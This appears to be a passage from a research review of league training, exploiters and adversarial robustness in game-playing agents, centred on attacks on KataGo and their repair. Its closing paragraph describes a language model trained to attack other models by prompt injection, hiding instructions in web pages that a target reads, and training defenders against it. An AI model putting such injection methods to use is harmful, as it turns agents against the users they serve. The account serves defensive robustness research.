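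The method therefore needs a large collection of expert games, which many problems don't have. Starting from human play also affects which weaknesses the league is likely to find. Every exploiter started from the imitation agent, and the penalty discouraged it from moving far away, so its search probably favoured strategies that resemble human play. That suits a program whose opponents will be human. But the cyclic attack in Go looks nothing like ordinary play, and the adversary that found it had started from random weights. A random start would probably have failed in StarCraft, where an agent with no human data hardly learned to play.

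In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter a specific goal. They report that these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agents and in the league as a whole.

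## Cheaper leagues, and strong agents trained without one

Few developers can afford a league on AlphaStar's scale. Some have built smaller leagues with more efficient exploiters, while others have dropped the exploiters and concentrated on self-play.

### A league at a thirtieth of the scale

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent trained a StarCraft II agent that played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map. Training took 57 days on 144 graphics processors and consumed data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate.

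Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built few types of unit. They attribute this to the resets, in which exploiters restart from the imitation agent. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agent within one training period after a reset, but at Tencent's scale a period with the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters stayed too weak to threaten the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

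The team therefore changed where exploiters start. They trained six variants of the imitation agent on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started exploiters from these. They also let exploiters build on earlier ones. At the end of a period, a new exploiter continued from an older one that had won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If there were several, it continued from the one closest to 50%. If there were none, it started from an imitation agent.

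The team also used hand-written rules to teach the main agent basic counters, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. Late in training, they added a penalty for straying too far from its own version from about 12 hours earlier.

Han and colleagues tested these changes in week-long runs, measuring relative population performance against the copied AlphaStar league. The new exploiters barely improved the league as a whole but clearly improved its main agents. The rules added a little more, and the penalty added a lot.

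Versions from the last ten days of training won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. The agent did not have to move a camera, and nobody played it more than 13 times. The one player who won a game said the agent was poor at handling several tasks at once.

### Giving exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, re-ran AlphaStar's league for ten days and saw the same decline, as the exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. Their system, ROA-Star, narrows the search by giving most exploiters a strategy from a human game, which stays fixed until the next reset.

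Some exploiters receive the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. They start from the main agent's latest weights and look for mistakes in how it controls its units. Others receive the strategies the main agent follows least accurately. They start from the imitation agent and earn a reward for each correct item in the build order until their first mistake. A looser reward had let agents collect points for common units while skipping the unusual ones the strategy depended on.

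The main agent also learned to model its opponent. Huang and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings from the visible ones. The agents received this network's summary of the opponent's strategy as an input, and were rewarded for scouting that made the predictions more accurate. This raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against an agent specialized in one Stalker strategy, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other specialists.

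The table shows the effect of each change after five days of training with the same resources. Each figure is a main agent's lowest win rate against any other main agent in the comparison.

| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar re-run | 6% |
| With randomly chosen goals for exploiters | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With goals chosen as above | 21% |
| ROA-Star (chosen goals and opponent modelling) | 50% |

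After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player in its own league and in the AlphaStar re-run. The re-run's main agent won 1% of its games against its hardest opponent. This does not show that ROA-Star would beat DeepMind's agent, because the re-run used far less computation than the original. The opponents were also either ordinary main agents or exploiters trained against other versions.

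The matches against professionals are a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star after it had trained for 50 days, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. Its win rate started high and fell as the players learned. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. That is true of these 20-game series, but the decline leaves open whether the players would have found one in another 20 games.

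They also point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes in the games DeepMind released. DeepMind's held-out test strategies included a cannon rush, so a good score against one version of a strategy evidently does not guarantee a defence against a human's version.

### Learning from the main agent's own evaluation

An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses gets one signal per game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add a signal at every step by using the main agent's network, which estimates the value $Q$ of each action it could take. If the exploiter's action leads to state $s'$, its reward becomes

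$$r - \alpha\gamma \max_{a} Q_{\text{main}}(s', a),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ is a small weight and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, reaching a position that the main agent values at −0.5 earns the exploiter about 0.01 more than reaching one it values at +0.5. The method also subtracts a constant, so that the exploiter cannot profit by prolonging a game it is already winning.

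Bairamian and colleagues tested this in Ubisoft's sword-fighting game *For Honor*, using one machine to run the game, two graphics processors and no human data. In about 100 hours, the new league produced 16 exploiters that could beat the current main agent in 85% of games, compared with 13 in the ordinary league, where exploiters learned only from wins and losses. The new league's best main agent won 80% of 1,000 duels against the ordinary league's best. This is a large gain for a small change, but Bairamian and colleagues did not test either agent against a new exploiter.

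The method also depends on how accurately the main agent evaluates positions. KataGo rated its position as almost certainly won until shortly before the cyclic capture, so this reward would have penalized an exploiter for most of that attack. The signal is most useful for weaknesses that the main agent's evaluation partly reflects. In Connect 4, an exploiter that learned only from its opponent's flawed evaluation failed, while one that gave that evaluation a weight of 0.01 learned faster than usual.

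### The same exploiter against every training method

The exploiter that beat a league-trained agent in about 94% of games comes from *FightLadder* (2024), in which Wenzhe Li, Zihan Ding and colleagues compared training methods on the video game Street Fighter II. Both sides played the same character, and the agents saw only the screen. Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints the results.

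Each method started from an agent that had trained against the game's strongest built-in opponent. The researchers trained each exploiter against the highest-rated agent from one method until the exploiter stopped improving. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen, with win rates averaged over three runs.

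| Training method | Steps (millions) | Best Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Both sides learn against each other's current version | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one side learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
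| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league agent had the highest rating on the left and came close to it on the right. But the exploiter beat the league agent about as often as it beat agents that trained for a fourteenth as many steps and only against each other's current version. Results varied by up to five points between runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The thesis concludes that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The table supports this, but the gain is small.

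Human players beat the agents rather consistently without training an exploiter. The agents defended against ordinary attacks but lost to simple tactics, such as crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. These leagues ran on one server with eight graphics processors and used no human games, so the results are better evidence about small leagues than about AlphaStar's. A developer with little compute is in the same position as Li and colleagues, though.

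### Regularized self-play

Self-play can cycle because each player chases the other's latest weakness. Regularization discourages this by penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy. In the product game from *ApproxED*, one player picks $x$ to make $xy$ large and the other picks $y$ to make it small. The regularized updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\big(y - \alpha(x - x_0)\big), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta\,\big(-x - \alpha(y - y_0)\big),$$

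where $(x_0, y_0)$ is the reference and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull towards it. Without the pull, and with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% at every step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the players instead settle down, and the squared distance from their settling point shrinks by about 9% per step.

The pull toward the reference makes the players settle away from the equilibrium. If the reference is $(1, 0)$, they settle at $(0.2, -0.4)$, which is 0.45 from the equilibrium at $(0, 0)$. Making that point the new reference and repeating the process reduces the distance to 0.2, and another round reduces it to 0.09.

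DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 agent for Stratego, used this scheme at scale. Stratego is a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so playing predictably is a serious disadvantage. DeepNash reached top-level play without a league, using one learner and a reference policy that changed during training. A later Stratego agent by Samuel Sokota and colleagues went further with a simpler form of regularization. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes that Stratego agent's play as superhuman.

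That simpler form is magnetic mirror descent, which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\, q(A) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, $\rho$ is the reference policy, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The last term keeps each update small. If $\rho$ plays every action equally often, the middle term rewards randomness. PPO already has an optional bonus for randomness and its own limit on update size, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO would do as well with the right settings.

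Both are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. There is some theoretical support for using them in self-play. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that one such method approaches the equilibrium of the regularized game even with hidden information. The guarantee covers the best policy that appears during training, which may not be the last one.

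### Comparing the methods by exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs that compute exact exploitability in five games, each with millions of information states, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared three policy-gradient methods with PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, a method based on counterfactual regret minimization, and DeepNash's algorithm. They tried 50 random settings for each method in each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. The study took 7,000 training runs.

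The policy-gradient methods were the least exploitable overall and performed about equally well. PSRO did poorly in three of the games but sometimes found an equilibrium in a fourth. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's algorithm matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse.

Populations may still be useful despite these results. Rudolph and colleagues tested the original version of PSRO but none of its many successors, and they did not test a league with exploiters. Four of the five games resemble one another, and every run stopped at 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling for all the methods. The comparison does show that an untuned self-play agent is a poor baseline. The settings that worked encouraged randomness more strongly than is usual in single-player problems, so earlier studies may have missed them.

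### A self-play agent on a public ladder

Straka and colleagues applied the same idea to Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players grow armies on a grid and try to capture the enemy's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. The agent started from random weights and trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against a current copy of itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

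A random player almost never captures a distant base, so training started with the bases close together and moved them apart as the agent improved. The team then deployed a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones, which made the agent 65 Elo points stronger on average. They suggest that the averaged network retains replies to opponents that the latest version no longer meets, which would make averaging a low-compute substitute for keeping old opponents, but they did not test this explanation directly.

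Over two months on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189–67 against the player the community considers the best ever, and 32–18 against the other top-rated human.

The ladder results show that the agent is stronger than the players there. The 256 games against one expert add some evidence about exploitability, since a weakness that a strong human could easily learn to use would probably have produced a worse score. They don't rule out a weakness that no human has thought of, like the one in KataGo that Kellin Pelrine learned to use by studying a trained exploiter's games. Straka and colleagues report no such exploiter for their agent. Training one would take relatively little compute, because their simulator can run more than 40 million game turns per second on one processor.

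### When a league seems to pay for itself

The case for a league is strongest in games where agents trained by self-play miss whole strategies, as they do in StarCraft II. In Generals.io, all units are alike, and gradually moving the bases farther apart was enough for an agent to learn the game through self-play.

Exploiters must also learn to beat the main agent before its strategy changes. This takes a good starting point, such as human games or an earlier exploiter, and enough compute. TStarBot-X used 64 of its 96 training processors for exploiters. Developers can check whether that compute is well used by tracking how often each new exploiter beats the current main agent. If the rate falls towards zero, they can train one exploiter for much longer as a further check.

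For hidden-information games that self-play can explore, well-tuned regularized self-play is the better method to try first. A league is worth adding only if it makes the agent harder to exploit than spending the same compute on more self-play would. The Street Fighter league did not do this, and the StarCraft studies did not test for it with a new exploiter.

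## Testing whether repairs protect against new exploiters

A repaired agent usually beats the exploiter it trained against, but that is little evidence that it will beat a new one. Gleave and colleagues' humanoid runners learned to beat the blocker they retrained against, then lost to new blockers. A developer can test any repaired agent the same way by freezing it and training a new exploiter against it. This test is harder to pass than AlphaStar's test on 17 held-out strategies, because none of those strategies was trained to beat AlphaStar.

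*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to three repairs of KataGo, and all three failed. Go had seemed a favourable case because KataGo was already far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the cyclic attack was already known and is one that a novice can learn to defend against in minutes.

### What to measure

The cost of the new exploiter is the most direct measure. Let $C(\pi')$ be the compute needed to train an opponent $\pi'$. Tseng and colleagues define the training-compute robustness of an agent $\pi$ as

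$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} \big\{\, C(\pi') : \Pr[\pi' \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1 - p \,\big\},$$

where $\pi'$ may use no more compute per move than $\pi$. A measured cost is only an upper limit on $R_p$. Repeating the agent's own training would produce an equal, which wins half its games, so the 50% level can never cost more than the agent did. Dividing by the agent's own training cost gives a fraction that is comparable across agents.

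It also matters how quickly the exploiter's win rate falls as the victim searches more. A useful baseline is the win rate of a copy of the victim whose search stays fixed. If the exploiter's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, extra search reduces the weakness less than it improves ordinary play.

Finally, someone has to look at the games and decide whether the exploit is a variant of the old one or a new kind. Suppose an observer who knows how the game will go picks a few moments for a person of ordinary skill, who lacks that knowledge, to take over from the agent. If the person would consistently do much better, Tseng and colleagues say the agent is not "human-robust". None of the repaired Go programs met this standard. Against every cyclic attack, for example, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it in time.

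All these results depend on the new exploiter's starting point. Tseng and colleagues started some exploiters from the finished cyclic adversary and others from a copy saved early in its training, before it had learned the cyclic attack. The early copy had trained for only 164 days on a V100 graphics processor and could beat KataGo only when KataGo didn't search. Starting from a strong player worked poorly. An exploiter that began as a copy of the unrepaired KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps, even though KataGo was vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

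### Adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began the first repair in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and KataGo learned from these games in the usual way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the attack.

A repaired network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's website. But after another 168 million training steps, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, but formed the ring in the middle of one side instead of the corner.

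Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. In the table, each exploiter trained against the network in its row. The last column gives the exploiter's training compute, including that of any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the network's. The original adversary's share is 10% here rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more compute.

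| KataGo network | Cyclic exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at higher search | Exploiter's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training on cyclic positions as the May 2023 one, yet its exploiter did better. The later exploiter was stronger, and the networks probably did not become weaker. The later exploiter also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the exploiter trained against that network, so the December result had understated the network's weakness.

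Between those two tests, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the new exploiters' games to KataGo's training. This was very effective against those exploiters. The cyclic one's win rate fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network, both at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 exploiter further, against the May 2024 network, and it reached the 56% win rate in the last row. This took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. They stopped while the win rate was still rising because training against a deeper search takes a lot of compute.

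The May 2024 network is superhuman at an estimated 64 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many, it still loses more than half its games to this exploiter.

### The gift exploit

One exploiter of the December 2023 network, trained from the early copy of the adversary, learned a new attack. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits after training with about 6% as much compute as the network had used.

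The exploit begins when KataGo plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two KataGo stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. The exploiter has arranged the board so that the recapture would recreate an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life, which decides the game. KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives the moves the rule forbids as input. Even without the rule, giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo.

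KataGo needs to search only a few moves ahead to detect the exploit, and the exploiter's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, could carry out the attack by hand when KataGo used one visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues suggest that KataGo must search the gift move deeply enough to choose it, but not deeply enough to find what follows. A cyclic attack avoids this difficulty because the attacker can induce the decisive mistake many moves before the capture.

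Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. The weakness had apparently been there all along, and training against cyclic attacks had not affected it. This exploiter beat the December 2023 network, but after Wu added the gift positions to the training, the May 2024 network beat the exploiter in all 200 test games at 512 visits.

This run also shows how a test can go wrong. The exploiter learned to drag out games with long repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, where the software scored the board as it stood. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. The team first cut the share to 22% by counting these games as losses, then ended the behavior by penalizing them more than ordinary losses. In several runs, the victim's settings also made it weaker in training than in evaluation, which inflated the exploiter's training win rates. A team that relied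 on those rates could have moved on to harder opponents too early.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand covers only attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the unrepaired KataGo of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that attacker stops rising.
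2. Freeze the victim and train the attacker further against it, starting from the attacker of the previous round.

The mixture in step 1 is a compromise. In trial runs, a larger share of games against the attacker often weakened the victim's ordinary play, and a much smaller share slowed its learning. Even with this mixture, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and lost to it in 66% of games, though it was still far stronger than any human.

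In each round, the victim quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the older attackers because, as in a small league, its training data still included games from every earlier round.

The victim's success was partly due to weak attackers. Attackers five, six and eight got stuck, and did poorly against their own victims when those victims used 16 or more visits. A developer who stopped after round eight might have concluded that the victim was safe. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat every earlier victim, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues think the stuck attackers had settled on the first approach that partly worked.

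The ninth attacker descended from all the others, though no victim had trained against it. For a stricter test, Tseng and colleagues trained two more exploiters that had never played against the intermediate victims. One started from the early copy of the original adversary and the other from the finished adversary. The table gives their results against the final victim.

| Exploiter | Cost as a share of the victim's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
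|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from the early copy | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, from the finished adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

Both new exploiters use cyclic attacks. The one that started from the early copy leaves many of its stones open to capture on the next move and gets the victim to build its ring with gaps. When the exploiter finally threatens a gap, the victim fills it, which removes the ring's last liberty. A person could avoid this by playing almost anywhere else. The other new exploiter begins the game by passing several times.

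The exploiters used 600 visits in these games and the victim used 512, so the exploiters might have won only because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the exploiters' search. The exploiters still won more than half their games with 64 visits, and at least 13% with no search.

The two new exploiters' low win rates at 4,096 visits (4% and 5%) do not prove that the repair worked, because the ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the same victim with the same search. A strong attack existed, and the two exploiters had missed it. Their progress had levelled off, but so had the original adversary's before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search.

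### Replacing the convolutional network

All the Go programs known to lose to cyclic attacks probably used convolutional networks. A comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* expressed more than 70% confidence that this design and a shortage of cyclic positions in the training data together explained the weakness. The third repair tested the role of the design. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch on games it played against itself.

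The resulting program learned more slowly than KataGo and was weaker with the same amount of search, but it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost to the original cyclic adversary in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although neither had trained against the other. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits.

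The exploiter took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer because that total includes all the training of the original adversary. The further training alone took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the transformer's 563. Neither figure is a good measure of how hard the transformer is to exploit compared with KataGo, since the transformer was a small network trained for a short time.

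Pelrine built a small position by hand to isolate the mistake. Black was winning on an 11×11 board, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Moving one stone broke the ring without changing who was winning, and the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The exploiter that beat the transformer also beat a convolutional network the team had trained in the same way, so its attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers. In both networks the weakness appeared early in training and did not shrink as they grew stronger.

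The training data is therefore the main suspected cause. In self-play, both sides evaluate rings in the same way, so neither has a reason to set one up and the games contain few examples. The transformer's one loss to a professional supports this idea. It came from a notoriously difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo also misplayed. KataGo learned the sequence only after its developers added positions from it by hand. The transformer trained without those positions and developed a similar weakness. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the cyclic attack.

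### What the victims learned

Defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A single round of defence took between 8 and 85 GPU-days. Being safe against all attacks takes far more, because the defender has to find each attack before training against it, and so has to train most of the attackers too. An attacker needs only one attack that works. At the average for these rounds, a hundred rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days of attacker training, more than the entire training of the May 2024 KataGo.

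The victims did not learn the general idea that a ring can be captured. The nine attackers varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. Inside the ring, the second built a very large group and the ninth built a small diamond. A person would see these as the same attack with the same defence, but each was different enough to win games against its victim.

A little of the protection carried over to an exploiter that had no part in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues tested the successive victims against the cyclic exploiter of the December 2023 KataGo. The victims got steadily better against it over the first four rounds but did not improve over the last five. The final victim lost only 5% of its games to this exploiter.

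Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. The ninth attacker had never trained against the December 2023 network, but it won 66% of its games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Its attack therefore worked against two networks that had been repaired in quite different ways. The gift exploiter, by contrast, won no games against the unrepaired KataGo or the transformer.

### The case for partial success

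*Beyond the Board* argues that the two kinds of adversarial training at least made new attacks take more compute to find. This is true of the attacks that work against deep search. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, the one that beat the May 2024 network 3,671, and the ninth attacker 7,337. But KataGo's own training had grown as well, so beating it still took about a tenth of the compute used to train it. Anyone who had kept an older exploiter could avoid most of the compute needed for a new attack.

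One new exploiter trained against the nine-round victim needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of its games at 256 visits, less compute than the original adversary had needed against the unrepaired KataGo. The original adversary's attack, once found, soon worked at thousands of visits too, but the new exploiters' attacks did not. A user who runs the repaired program with a deep search therefore gets some protection from an attacker with modest compute.

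The range of working attacks also seems to have narrowed. The original adversary's shapes varied, but the cyclic exploiter of the December 2023 network built almost the same shape in every game. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack by hand at 512 visits. But he copied the larger ring from the May 2024 attack on his third try, against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. If the remaining attacks include one that a person can learn in a few games, the repair gives little protection against people who study published exploits.

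### Untested ideas, and KataGo since

Since any fixed attack is easy to defend against, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might also protect against others. This would require producing attacks with much less compute. Latent adversarial training might do this by disturbing the network's internal activations directly, instead of searching for a sequence of moves that has the same effect. It is unclear whether the disturbances would resemble those that real positions cause.

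They also suggest training methods that might find cyclic attacks unaided, such as policy-space response oracles or the regularized self-play of DeepNash. But regularization mainly stops players from cycling through strategies, and the problem in Go seems to be that self-play seldom reaches the relevant positions. A population method would need enough compute to find the attack through its own best-response search. Their last suggestion is to let the victim keep learning while it is in use. An attacker could then no longer practise against a frozen copy, but the victim would have to notice the attack and learn from it before losing too many games.

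According to the KataGo project's training page, the first official release to support transformer networks came out in July 2026, the project began switching its self-play to them in late August, and a transformer is now its strongest network. The project rates its networks by playing them against one another, which cannot reveal a weakness that they all share, and the page has nothing on cyclic attacks. The 2024 experiment is a reason not to expect the new design to remove the weakness to these attacks, although the new networks are much stronger than the transformer in that experiment and, unlike it, come from a project that has included cyclic positions in its training. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's network that combined convolutions with transformer layers. It did better on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some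 of them.

### Whether more varied exploiters help

Each round of the KataGo experiment used a single attacker descended from the previous one, and all nine attackers found cyclic attacks, so the victim saw little variety. Czempin and Gleave had already proposed in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) that repairs fail against new exploiters because the agent has trained against too few kinds of opponent. They trained agents against a population of opponents in two simple simulated games, then trained new exploiters against those agents. These exploiters needed more training steps to succeed than exploiters trained against agents from ordinary self-play, and larger populations gave more protection.

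In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) ran a fresh-exploiter test in a resource-sharing game. At each of 100 steps, six agents each choose whether to claim a single unit of a resource or yield it. A lone claimer takes the whole unit. If several claim, a fraction $c$ of the unit is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least so far. Cooperative agents do best by taking turns, but a selfish agent that always claims can then take everything. The cooperators have to notice this and claim often enough to deter it, without wasting resources when everyone is cooperating.

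Savcı trained some cooperators against a fixed agent that always claims. He trained others in a league, against a growing pool of exploiters that had each learned to beat an earlier version of the cooperators. He then froze the cooperators and trained a new selfish agent against them. The table shows how much the new agent took as a multiple of its fair share, so 1 is fair and a lone selfish agent that took everything would score 6.

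| Share wasted when agents compete ($c$) | Trained against a fixed opponent | Trained in a league | Fall in the excess over a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 84% |

League training cut the selfish agent's total take by 27% to 46%, and the part above its fair share by more than half at every setting. The excess is the better analogue of exploitability, since the selfish agent would get its fair share anyway. This is clearer evidence for leagues than the Street Fighter study gave, but it comes from a far simpler game, in which each agent has only two actions and can see how often every other agent has claimed.

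The new selfish agent learned to yield for most of the game, because the cooperators punished claiming, and to grab resources near the end, when little time was left for punishment. When $c$ was high, a simple script that always claimed, whatever the punishment, took more than the trained agent. Savcı therefore tested the cooperators against both and reported the worse result. A trained exploiter can miss an attack that takes no learning, so a few simple scripted opponents are an easy addition to the test.

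Training against varied opponents was also not enough. Savcı gave the same league training to agents with other standard objectives for fair sharing, and they remained either exploitable or wasteful. The league can only give an agent losses to learn from, and the agent's objective has to reward the behaviour that would prevent those losses.

Similar methods are now used for language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack other models by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material such as a web page that the target reads while doing a task for someone else. The attacker trained together with many defenders, because with only one it tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that trained against a learning attacker did better on held-out tests than those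 that trained against frozen attackers, even when the frozen attackers could try out and revise their attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks in held-out scenarios much better than its predecessors did. It also withstood every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition. However, most of the held-out attacks came from GPT-Red itself, and the human ones were a fixed set, which was easier to defend against in Go. The equivalent of Tseng and colleagues' test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it.
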